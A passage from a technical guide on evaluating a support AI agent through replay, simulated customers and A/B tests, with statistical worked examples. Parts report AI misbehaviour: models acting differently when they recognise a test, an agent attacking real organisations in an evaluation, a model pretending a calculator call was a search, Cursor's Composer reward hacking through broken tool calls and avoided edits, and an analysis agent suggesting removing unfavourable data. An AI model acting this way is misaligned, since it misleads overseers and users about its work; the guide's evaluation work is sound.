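Suppose the shop replays 3,000 conversations and the verdicts differ in 300. The candidate passes 180 that the current version fails, and fails 120 that the current version passes. McNemar's test gives 60²/300 = 12, well above 3.84, so the two-point gain is probably real. (These figures are invented.)

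Fin also finds backtests much more efficient than A/B tests, in which each version handles different conversations. By the sample-size rule used earlier, an A/B test needs about 6,200 live conversations per group to detect a rise in the pass rate from 80% to 82%. If the two versions' results differ as often as in the example, a backtest needs about 2,000 conversations, each run through both versions.

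### When the stored conversation stops fitting

Suppose the shop replays the kettle conversation with a candidate that tries to save sales. After finding order 1041, the candidate asks whether the customer would like to keep the kettle for 10% off. Her next stored message is "yes", which she wrote in reply to a question about cancelling, but in the replay it reads as accepting the discount. The order stays open and a database check records a failure, although the real customer would probably have turned the offer down.

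Mismatches like this add up in long conversations. If each stored reply had a 10% chance of no longer fitting, only 66% of conversations with four such replies would have every reply still fit (0.9⁴). Discarding the rest would bias the comparison, because those are the conversations in which the candidate behaved differently.

Tool results also go out of date. The kettle shipped the day after the conversation, so a lookup today would return a shipped order, and a candidate would be right not to cancel it. Connecting the replay to the real `cancel_order` tool would be worse, since it might cancel an order a customer still wants.

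The shop could return the stored tool results instead, but these cover only the calls that the old version made. In the kettle conversation, the old version tried to cancel the order once and the tool timed out. A better candidate would wait for the error and try again, but the log has no result for a second attempt. Restoring a snapshot of the database, as researchers do when they replay a run with one step changed, would fix the stale order status but wouldn't determine whether the retry succeeds.

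### Replaying only the last turn

A team can avoid mismatched replies by stopping after the candidate's first new response. *AI Evals* calls this "N-1 testing". The team supplies all but the last turn of a real conversation and tests the candidate's next response. Husain and Shankar say this often works better than simulating the customer, although it is less flexible.

The shop could replay the kettle conversation up to the point where the customer agrees, then check whether the candidate waits for the tool's result before confirming. This doesn't test whether the candidate would have found the right order, because the old version has already found it.

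OpenAI tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. They cut each replayed conversation at a random user message, generated the next response with a newer model and had another model check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured the same behaviours in live traffic.

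Where a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But many rates barely changed, and assuming no change was hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, replay gave a better estimate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours.

The worst prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay set-up and the live system, which they found by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its live behaviour. A shop should also replay its current version, instead of comparing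 the candidate with old logs, so that faults in the set-up affect both versions.

The choice of conversations matters most when a team can replay only a few. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a model look for turns where the next response could change the user's progress, and ranked conversations by their most critical turns. They measured how well offline scores agreed with A/B results, using an F1 score that penalises both wrong predictions and missed effects. F1 was 66% with the 100 top-ranked conversations and 32% with 100 random ones from the same pool. With 1,000 conversations, the gap was only three points. The shop might start with conversations that contain tool errors, although a targeted sample wouldn't show how often failures occur overall.

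### Emulating tool results

When the log has no result for a tool call, a program or model can supply one. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, using a language model to write the missing results. The model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past calls and results, and read-only network services.

To test realism, they showed another model a real continuation and an emulated one and asked which was real. It chose the emulated one 11.6% of the time when the emulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. The test measured whether the results looked plausible, not whether they were correct. An emulator at the shop could return a plausible success message for a retry that would have timed out again, so the shop should test both a success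 and another timeout.

Emulation can also test changes to tools. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) describes intercepting an agent's web requests and returning edited pages. The agent was upgrading a software project, and its documentation included a tip recommending a command-line tool. The agent ignored the tip in every run, even after the team moved and reworded it. It used the tool in all five runs when shown a warning that its current plan would cause build failures. The shop could similarly try a blunter timeout message on its agent before asking anyone to change the order system.

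### Simulated customers

A language model playing the customer can answer questions the real customer was never asked, so the conversation can continue after the candidate departs from the log. But simulated customers tend to be too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

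On a 0–100 index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers, though the newest proprietary models in the main comparison were from the GPT-5 family of 2025. The real gap could be wider, because the human participants were acting out written instructions and customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient.

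A team can limit the errors that simulation introduces by starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns. In tests by Li and colleagues, F1 rose from 68% with no simulated turns to 82% with three, then fell to 76% with eight. However, they chose the best depth using the same data, and a larger comparison left the benefit uncertain. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from extra turns in preliminary experiments. Those experiments counted misbehaviour in single responses, while Meta was predicting whether users would come back, which probably depends more on how a conversation develops.

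### Running a new version in the background

Fin sometimes runs a change "dark" at 0% of traffic before any customer sees it. The live system executes the new version, and engineers check for errors and slow responses. This avoids stale data because the new version works with current orders and faults.

At the shop, both versions would receive the customer's message, but only the current one would reply. The candidate could look up orders, but the harness would have to intercept its `cancel_order` calls, because it might otherwise cancel an order before the customer had agreed. Timing can also distort the comparison, since once the current version cancels order 1041, the candidate's lookup may show it as already cancelled.

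The customer still sees and answers only the current version's messages. If the current version asks about the kettle when the candidate would have asked about the lamp, her "yes" fits the candidate's question no better than a stored reply would. Running the candidate in the background is therefore good for finding crashes, delays and bad first responses, but it can't show how a customer would react to the candidate.

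### Predicting the result of an A/B test

Some researchers have tried to predict A/B results directly, with systems that abstain when unsure. Two studies come from Squoosh, a company that tests websites. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) showed a model screenshots of two web pages, asked it repeatedly which had won and accepted only unanimous answers in the final test. Five months later, *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained on people's browsing to simulate 1,000 shoppers on each page. Only Meta's study concerned an agent, a conversational assistant that uses tools.

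| Study | A/B comparisons | Share where it predicted a winner | Correct when it did | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dooskin, web pages | 109 | 30% | 76% | 94% by always picking the new page |
| Pasula and colleagues, web pages | 318 | 74% | 90% | 53% by always picking the new page |
| Li and colleagues, AI assistant | 113 | 66% | 77% | 33% from the uncorrected offline score |

The first two baselines cover only the tests where the system predicted a winner. Dooskin's accuracy on those tests was 76%, but always picking the new page would have scored 94%. With only 33 predictions, the result doesn't settle whether the method works, but it shows why accuracy should be compared with a baseline.

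The second Squoosh result is much stronger. If "inconclusive" counts as a third answer, the system was right in 84.0% of all 318 tests, compared with 43.1% for always picking the new page. But Pasula and colleagues don't know how many of the tested websites appear in the model's training data, and they left out tests that lasted 21 days or less.

In Meta's study, 58 of 75 predictions were correct and none pointed in the wrong direction, while the other 17 A/B results were inconclusive. Much of this success came from knowing whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. All 33 predictions were correct when the tiers differed, compared with 25 of 42 when the tiers matched, as they would for most prompt changes. In the same-tier comparisons, the advantage over the uncorrected score was too small to establish. The study also predicted user engagement, which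 is a poor measure for the shop, since a customer may come back because her order wasn't cancelled.

Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built simulated users from anonymised data on real users' behaviour. The simulations predicted the direction of the results in 40 A/B tests with 75–80% accuracy, depending on the metric. With so few tests, the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points.

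*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when an offline result is good enough to skip the A/B test. A team needs a record of the offline and live effects of comparable past changes to learn how well offline effects predict live ones. Agreement between a judge and human graders doesn't show this. With that record, the team can release a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test, depending on the risk of being wrong.

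In Schultzberg's invented support-agent example, offline results explain 60% of the variation in live effects. If the team accepts a 10% risk of error, it can release changes that improve the offline score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. Even with such a strong relationship, about 80% of changes need an A/B test.

When applied to 183 real headline tests, the rule called for an A/B test every time. A model had rated how informative each headline was, and its ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. A team that starts skipping A/B tests should still run them on a random share of the changes it would otherwise release without one, so that it notices if the offline score stops predicting live results.

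### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations. When AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up report in October, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

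Replaying real traffic removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each was a test. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional evaluation they tried as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. GPT-5.2 also mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to elicit scheming, but in fewer than 0.02% of replayed or real conversations.

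These figures come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An agent's replay can contain more clues that it is a test, such as an emulated tool result in the wrong format or a system date that doesn't match the customer's "Monday". A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Replay covers only situations that have already come up. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. Teams therefore still need artificial tests for rare and dangerous situations, where models recognise tests most easily.

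## How an A/B test of an agent works

An A/B test shows how live customers respond to a new version of an agent, which replays and simulations can only approximate. The test randomly splits customers into two groups, called arms, and gives one arm the current version and the other the new one. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance is evidence that the version caused it.

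### Planning the test

Suppose the example shop's agent handles all kinds of support requests, a fifth of which are cancellations. The team has changed the harness so that the agent waits for the result of `cancel_order` before replying, and the harness retries the call if it times out. The team writes down its plan before the test starts.

| Decision | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Difference between arms | The harness change only, with the same model, prompt and other tools |
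| Unit of randomisation | The customer |
| Main metric | Share of requests resolved, with no further contact about the same problem within seven days |
| Metrics that must not worsen | Cancellations without consent, handovers to staff, response time and cost |
| Duration | At least two full weeks, and longer if the sample size requires it |
| Stopping rule | One analysis at the end, unless the new version harms customers |

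The arms should differ only in the change under test. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) describes a test at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Both arms used the same model, but only one arm's agent could search code by meaning. If Cursor had changed the model too, it couldn't have told which change caused a difference in the results. The shop's change has two parts, waiting and retrying, so its test will measure their combined effect.

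The main metric should reflect what customers came for. Session length is easy to record, but it can rise simply because a model is wordier, according to *Why traditional A/B testing breaks down for AI products*, an article by GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software. Ratings can also mislead, because only some users leave them. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tested versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and received ratings for only about 5% of interactions. Users who left ratings also tended to send more messages. If a new version changes which users leave ratings, the average can change even when the quality of the work hasn't.

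For each metric that must not worsen, the team should decide in advance how much worse it could get and still be acceptable. Suppose the agent hands 10% of conversations in each arm to staff. With 1,500 conversations per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±2 percentage points, so the team can't rule out a 2-point rise in handovers. If the shop would object to a rise that small, it needs a larger test.

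### Randomising users, accounts or conversations

If an agent treats every conversation as new, a team can randomise by conversation. Chen and colleagues did this with OpenHands. They randomly assigned a version to each new conversation and kept it if the user returned to that conversation, but the same user could get a different version in their next conversation.

Memory makes this risky. Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes on its customers. If the new version records that a customer prefers store credit, the old version might offer her credit in her next conversation, and the result would then depend on both versions. Even without stored notes, customers remember earlier conversations, and someone who received a false confirmation from one version may distrust the other.

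Randomising by user avoids both problems. It also lets the shop measure slower effects, such as whether customers order again. GrowthBook's *How do you A/B test an LLM when results aren't deterministic?* recommends it for LLM products and suggests calculating the assignment from the user's ID, so that each person gets the same version every time.

Users who share a workspace can still affect each other. If two colleagues share files or an agent's memory, one may work with material that the other's version produced. The team should then put the whole account in one arm. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that tests of business software typically do this anyway, because users under the same contract must have the same features. Assigning whole accounts leaves fewer independent units. A product with 50,000 users in 400 accounts has only 400 units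 to randomise, and a few large accounts may dominate the result.

### Whether variable outputs invalidate the test

GrowthBook argues that LLMs break a core assumption of A/B testing. In an ordinary test, everyone in an arm sees the same button or headline, but two customers using the same version of an agent may get different replies to the same request. GrowthBook says this can make a result impossible to interpret, because a bad one might mean that the version is worse or that it happened to produce poor replies during the test.

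The treatment in this test is the version of the agent with its whole range of behaviour. If the shop releases the new version, its replies to future customers will vary too, so the shop needs to know the average result over that range.

Randomisation still gives an unbiased estimate of that average. We can treat each conversation as having a hidden list of random numbers that fixes every choice the agent will make. Given that list, each version either would or wouldn't resolve the request. Random assignment balances these lists between the arms, just as it balances patient and impatient customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) make the general point in *Russian roulette* that any model with random outcomes can be rewritten as a distribution over fixed ones. They accept that random outcomes violate the standard assumption that a treatment always produces the same outcome in the same person.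 But they argue that causal inference doesn't require this assumption, and that many medical and social treatments don't satisfy it either.

Variable behaviour doesn't necessarily make the result noisier. Suppose one agent always resolves the requests of the same 60% of customers and never those of the rest, while another has a 60% chance with every customer. If the shop observes each customer once, both agents produce 60% successes and 40% failures, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of success with customer i and p is the average:

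average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ = p(1 − p)

The first term comes from the agent's randomness and the second from differences between customers. The total is the same however the variation is split between them. For metrics such as handling time, though, an erratic agent can add variance, so the test may need more customers. The standard error will include this added variance because the team calculates it from the observed results.

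Variable outputs do not break an A/B test, although GrowthBook claims they do. Its evidence includes research in which models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same tasks. That is a good reason not to trust a single run of a small test suite. But in an A/B test, thousands of customers each get a fresh run, and the confidence interval already allows for an unlucky set of replies. Much of GrowthBook's practical advice is sound: it calls an AI variant "a distribution" and recommends the usual statistical methods for comparing users' behaviour.

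### Versions that change and users who affect each other

GrowthBook is right to worry about versions that change during a test. Suppose the new version does 5 points better than the old one in the first week. The provider then updates its model, and in the second week the new version does 3 points worse than the old one. With equal traffic in both weeks, the shop would measure a 1-point gain, which is wrong for both the version it started testing and the one it would release.

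The team should keep each arm's model version, prompt, tools and settings constant where it can, and log them with every trace. If one arm changes, the test should start again. A change to both arms does less damage because they run at the same time, though it may still affect the new version's advantage.

Interference between users is harder to notice. If the shop's new version sends more cases to staff, the queue grows and customers in both arms wait longer, so the comparison understates the harm.

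Versions can also interfere with each other by learning from the same data. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five methods of learning which of 11 items people were most likely to click. When the methods pooled their data, those that rarely tried uncertain items did well because they benefited from what the others had discovered. When each method learned only from its own results, Thompson sampling, which keeps trying uncertain items, did significantly better than the rest. Another method that deliberately explored moved from last place to second.

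Jeunen's simulation is much simpler than a real product and doesn't show how often shared data reverses a result in practice. But an agent that saves successful solutions to a memory shared by both versions could have the same problem. The shop could give each version its own memory, although each would then learn from only part of the traffic.

### How many conversations the test needs

The sample-size rule introduced earlier also applies here. If the current version resolves 60% of requests and each customer has one conversation, the shop needs:

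- for a 5-point gain, 16 × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500 conversations per arm
- for a 1-point gain, 16 × 0.24 / 0.01² = 38,400 conversations per arm

The smaller gain matters because the harness change affects only cancellations, which are a fifth of requests. If the change raises the resolution rate for cancellations by 5 points and leaves other requests unchanged, the overall rate rises by 1 point. At 1,000 conversations a day, the shop would need 77 days to detect that gain.

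This shrinkage, known as dilution, is common. Heule and colleagues say their live test found a smaller effect than their offline tests because many requests to a coding agent don't require a search. In a test at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, only about 34% of the assigned customers saw the feature under test. A share that low reduces the average effect to about a third and multiplies the required sample by almost nine.

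Repeat customers increase the required sample size further, because someone with an unusual account may have trouble in every conversation. The correction is the same as for test tasks that resemble each other. With five conversations per customer and a correlation of 0.2 between the same customer's conversations, the test needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many conversations.

| Effect of the change | One conversation per customer | Five per customer, correlation 0.2 |
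|---|---|---|
| 5-point gain on all requests | 1,500 per arm | 2,800 per arm |
| 5-point gain on a fifth of requests | 38,400 per arm | 69,000 per arm |

If the shop randomised by customer but treated the conversations as independent, its false-positive rate would be about 14% instead of 5%. The error can be larger. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) simulated 1,000 groups of correlated observations in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*. The usual formula for independent data gave an average standard error of 0.0052, but the true value was 0.0090.

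The factor of 1.8 also assumes that every customer has the same number of conversations. Suppose 80% have two and 20% have 17. The average is still five, but the factor rises to about 3.2, because the frequent customers supply most of the data. Deng and colleagues therefore work from each user's totals. The shop would count a customer's conversations, N, and resolved conversations, S, and calculate S − pN, where p is the overall resolution rate in that arm. Then:

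standard error ≈ √[variance of (S − pN) / number of customers] / average N

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes this approach as especially popular because it is quick to compute. The approach gives the standard error for one arm. To get the standard error of the difference between the two arms, the shop squares each arm's standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum.

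Randomising by conversation largely avoids the penalty, because it spreads each customer's conversations across both arms. For an agent without memory, this may be worth the risk that one conversation influences a customer's behaviour in the next.

### Analysing only the affected requests

A team can also reduce dilution with trigger analysis, which compares only the users who encountered the change (Spotify, *What is Trigger Analysis?*). *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes this as common practice for features that few users reach. The shop would need about 1,500 cancellation conversations per arm, which it would collect in 15 days instead of 77. It could then multiply the gain on cancellations by their share of traffic to estimate the overall gain.

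The comparison is fair only if the version doesn't affect which conversations are counted. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states this as a formal assumption. The shop could easily violate it by counting only conversations in which the agent called `cancel_order`. Suppose each arm receives 1,000 cancellation requests, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Both versions resolve 70% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. The old version always calls the tool, but the new one sends 150 of the hard requests straight to staff without calling it, and staff also resolve 20% of them. Counting only conversations with the call would give the new version a resolution rate of 67% (570 of 850) and the old one 60%.

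| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Resolved among those with a call to `cancel_order` | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 570 of 850 (67%) |

The analysis would show a false 7-point gain, because the new version removed hard requests from its own count. To avoid this, the shop can select conversations by something that happens before the versions can differ. For example, it could run the same classifier on each customer's first message in both arms to identify conversations about cancellations.

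The shop should also check how many conversations each arm contributes. If traffic is split evenly, a gap as large as 1,000 to 850 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so it would reveal the problem. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) uses such checks before comparing the averages of triggered users. But matching counts don't prove that the groups are comparable, because a new version could drop some hard requests and add the same number of easy ones.

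The effects of a cancellation may also appear in a later conversation. In the kettle example, the customer might come back to ask why a parcel has arrived, and a classifier could label this a delivery problem. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) therefore counts all of a user's activity in the analysis period after the user first encounters the change. The shop could do the same by tracking everything that happens after a customer's first cancellation request.

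### Looking at results before the end

If the shop ran an ordinary significance test after each of ten equal batches and stopped at the first significant result, its false-positive rate would be about 19% instead of 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports that continuous checking can more than double the rate even in a test with 10,000 samples. It proposes p-values that remain valid no matter when the team looks or stops. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions were equally good.)

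Teams can also plan a limited number of early looks at the results. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method at Meta. Each day from day 5, the method estimates the probability that the new version will pass the usual test at the end. The team releases the version if this probability is high enough and drops it if the probability is low enough. Otherwise the test continues, and the final decision uses the ordinary threshold.

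Perini and colleagues evaluated the method on about 2,000 experiments, including some in which both arms received the same version. The average duration fell by 43%, from 14 days to about 8, although a test that never reached an early decision could run for 17 days. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, so the reduction might differ at 5%. They also had to correct for correlation between days, because many of the same users appeared every day.

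The team has to follow the stopping rule it chose. If the method recommends dropping a version and the team continues the test anyway, that version has more chances to win by luck. Stopping early because of harm, by contrast, can't increase the chance of wrongly declaring the new version better.

A test that ends because the result looks good will also tend to overstate the gain. The same happens when a team looks only at significant results from small tests. With 1,500 conversations per arm, an observed gain must be at least about 3.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is 1 point, every significant gain will be more than three times the true one. Perini and colleagues recommend correcting the estimate after an early stop, for example by shrinking it towards zero.

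### Many metrics and novelty

Checking many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, much as checking one metric many times does. If a change has no effect and the shop tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). GrowthBook gives 41% for five metrics, which implies a 10% false-positive rate for each; at 5%, the figure would be 23%. The shop can avoid the problem by basing its decision on one main metric and using the others for warnings and explanations, or by setting a stricter threshold for each metric.

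AI assistants have made it easier to search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and in some sessions it suggested removing unfavourable days. Meta now audits sessions for such requests and suggestions. Daley and colleagues advise fixing the metrics, success criteria and duration before the test begins, but letting people explore freely when debugging.

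A change can also look better at first because it is new. GrowthBook recommends running LLM tests for at least two weeks and being suspicious of a strong result that flattens after the first few days. Novelty can cause this pattern, but so can chance, because early results come from few users. To tell the two apart, a team can compare users' first week with their later weeks. Novelty probably matters more for a coding agent that people use every day than for the shop's agent, which most customers rarely contact.

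The two-week minimum conflicts with stopping as early as possible. A test that ends after eight days includes only one full week and leaves little time for novelty to wear off. If novelty is a serious concern, the shop should not release the new version before the end of the second week, even if the test meets the stopping rule sooner.

### Blind review of traces from both arms

An A/B test can show that a metric moved, but Anthropic says it gives less insight into the cause unless the team can review the transcripts thoroughly. The team can mix randomly chosen traces from both arms, remove version names and other clues, and have an expert mark the failure modes in each trace. Hiding the version matters because a reviewer who expects the new one to be better may forgive more of its mistakes.

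Suppose handovers to staff rise by 6 points among the shop's cancellation requests. The reviewer labels 200 random cancellation traces from each arm before the team reveals which version produced each one.

| Failure mode | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed before the tool responded | 14 | 0 |
| Stated the wrong refund | 5 | 6 |
| Handed over a case it had already solved | 4 | 16 |

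The harness change has fixed the early confirmations, as intended, but unnecessary handovers have risen from 4 to 16. If both versions were equally prone to this mistake, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The team rereads the 16 traces and finds that the harness retries the cancellation successfully but still passes the first timeout message to the agent. The agent assumes that the cancellation has failed and hands the case to a colleague. The team can change the harness to pass on only the final result, and then run a new test.

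The samples must be random within each arm. Reading only the conversations that went to staff might reveal the same bug, but it wouldn't give a fair comparison of failure rates, because the agent's version affects which conversations go to staff.

Blinding may also be imperfect, because a reviewer who sees an automatic retry in a trace can tell that the trace came from the new version. The shop can reduce this problem by hiding the retries from the reviewer and using code to check the timing of confirmations. It can also ask the reviewer to guess the version after labelling each trace. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, a second reviewer should check the failure modes that require the most judgement.

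Comparing many failure modes can also produce false positives. Chen and colleagues compared the arms of their OpenHands tests on 15 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the user, and highlighted the three with the lowest p-values in each test. If the features were independent and the arms did not really differ, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 54%. The comparisons also included only traces that users had rated. Such differences can suggest why satisfaction changed, but a team should confirm them on new traces before acting.

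## What online experiments have shown and when to run one

Most published A/B tests of agents come from companies testing their own products, and their reports often omit the number of users, the duration or the uncertainty of the results. The tests are still useful because they show how far live results can differ from offline ones and how a change can please users while making an agent worse.

### Cursor's tests of its coding agent

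Besides running the A/B test described earlier, Heule and colleagues tested Cursor's semantic search, which finds code by meaning, offline on codebase questions with known answers. The search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

The differences in their A/B test were much smaller. With semantic search, 0.3% more of the agent's code stayed in users' codebases, or 2.6% more in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without it, users sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests. The offline test measured something different, so its 12.5% gain is not directly comparable with these figures. Dilution, described earlier, explains part of the gap, and developers also keep or delete code for reasons unrelated to search.

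Heule and colleagues give no sample size, confidence interval or duration, and don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. These omissions matter for a figure as small as 0.3%. If 80% of edits normally stayed in place, detecting a rise of 0.3 points would take about 280,000 independent edits per arm. Cursor may well have that much traffic, but readers can't check without a sample size.

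In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read each user's reply to the agent's work for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations made a negligible difference to quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

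Each measure has blind spots. For example, a developer may keep faulty code because she hasn't noticed the fault. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor therefore looks for consistent movement across several measures.

Cursor also uses live feedback to train its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that turns users' responses into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The report again gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Because the new version was also faster, the tests can't separate the effect of better code from the effect of speed.

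The training process produced two kinds of reward hacking. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem when monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits had fallen, and changed the reward.

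These were faults in training, but the second could also make an A/B test misleading. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 80 of the 100 edits. If a new version replaces every risky edit with a question, users keep 72 of 80. The Keep Rate rises from 80% to 90%, even though users keep eight fewer edits. Reporting the number of edits alongside the Keep Rate would reveal the problem.

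### User ratings and predicted ratings in PULSE

Chen and colleagues compared versions of OpenHands in tests that covered over 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users. Each comparison lasted two to three weeks and collected at least 150 rated sessions per version. Most sessions had no rating, so the researchers developed a method called PULSE to use the unrated ones too.

Users could rate the agent from one to five stars after each stretch of work. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict these ratings from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to a shared repository. They combined the real and predicted ratings using prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for combining human labels with a judge's verdicts.

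| Change to the agent | Difference in user satisfaction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +5.86% | Yes |
| GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.8% | Yes |
| Showing users a task list that the agent updates | +3.1% | Yes |
| Summarising old messages after 80 steps instead of 120 | Small | No |

Changing the model made the largest difference. Summarising sooner should save about half a cent per step, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it doesn't make users less satisfied. But a non-significant result doesn't by itself rule out a meaningful drop in satisfaction.

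In the first comparison, the 95% interval from real ratings alone ran from −3.95% to 11.78%, so the result was inconclusive. Adding predicted ratings narrowed the interval to between 1.99% and 8.06%. Across the four comparisons, adding predicted ratings made the intervals 39.5% narrower on average. Achieving this with real ratings alone would take about 2.7 times as many of them.

This gain is larger than the predictions' accuracy seems to allow. When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the best possible ratio of the new interval's width to the old one is approximately:

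√(1 − ρ²)

Here, ρ is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. For the model Chen and colleagues used, it was 0.29, higher than for three LLM judges (0.14–0.23). A correlation of 0.29 should narrow the interval by only about 4%, and a 39.5% reduction would require about 0.80. One possible explanation for the larger reduction is that the model was trained on some of the same ratings it later helped to analyse. Its predictions would then match those ratings too closely, and the intervals would be too narrow. A team that copies the method should train its predictor on separate ratings.

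This matters for the conclusions, because the first model comparison and the planning test became significant only with the predicted ratings. The method also does not remove the bias from who chooses to leave a rating, because it assumes the predictor's errors are similar in rated and unrated sessions.

Chen and colleagues also compared users' ratings with seven coding benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. The two measures differed most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19.0% higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users.

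The paper reports a negative overall correlation, giving −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. With only seven data points, neither figure can be distinguished from zero. The ratings for each type of task are also imprecise, because some groups had as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the interval for 150 real ratings, 35 per version would give a margin of about ±16 percentage points. The results support testing with users, but they don't show that better benchmark scores generally make users less satisfied.

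Users' behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages, which Chen and colleagues read as a sign that people were giving up. Fewer messages could also mean that the agent finished sooner, and the number of messages alone wouldn't show which explanation was right. The lower ratings make their reading more plausible.

### Fin's experiments with delays and conversation history

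Fin runs one to two dozen A/B tests at a time. On The Experimentation Edge, a podcast hosted by GrowthBook's marketing chief, Fin's Pedro Tabacof says the company tests changes as small as a comma or full stop in a prompt, as well as many bug fixes. The main exceptions are business-critical fixes. Tabacof guesses that 20–30% of tests lead to a release, but Fin doesn't track the figure.

Fin reports that its agent resolved about 30% of conversations at launch in 2023 and now resolves 76%. It attributes the rise to many small improvements confirmed by A/B tests. But language models also improved greatly over the same period, so the overall rise can't show how much the testing contributed.

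*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes a late-2024 experiment on the agent Fin. The company wanted to know how much response time mattered but couldn't easily make Fin faster, so it added delays. It randomly assigned 90% of conversations to no added delay, and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% to delays of 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds respectively. Longer delays were rarer so that they would blend in with Fin's normal variation in response time.

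The delays raised the resolution rate by up to two percentage points. Most of this came from "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer leaves no feedback and doesn't ask for a person. Customers who got tired of waiting and left would count as resolved, so this part of the increase may not be an improvement.

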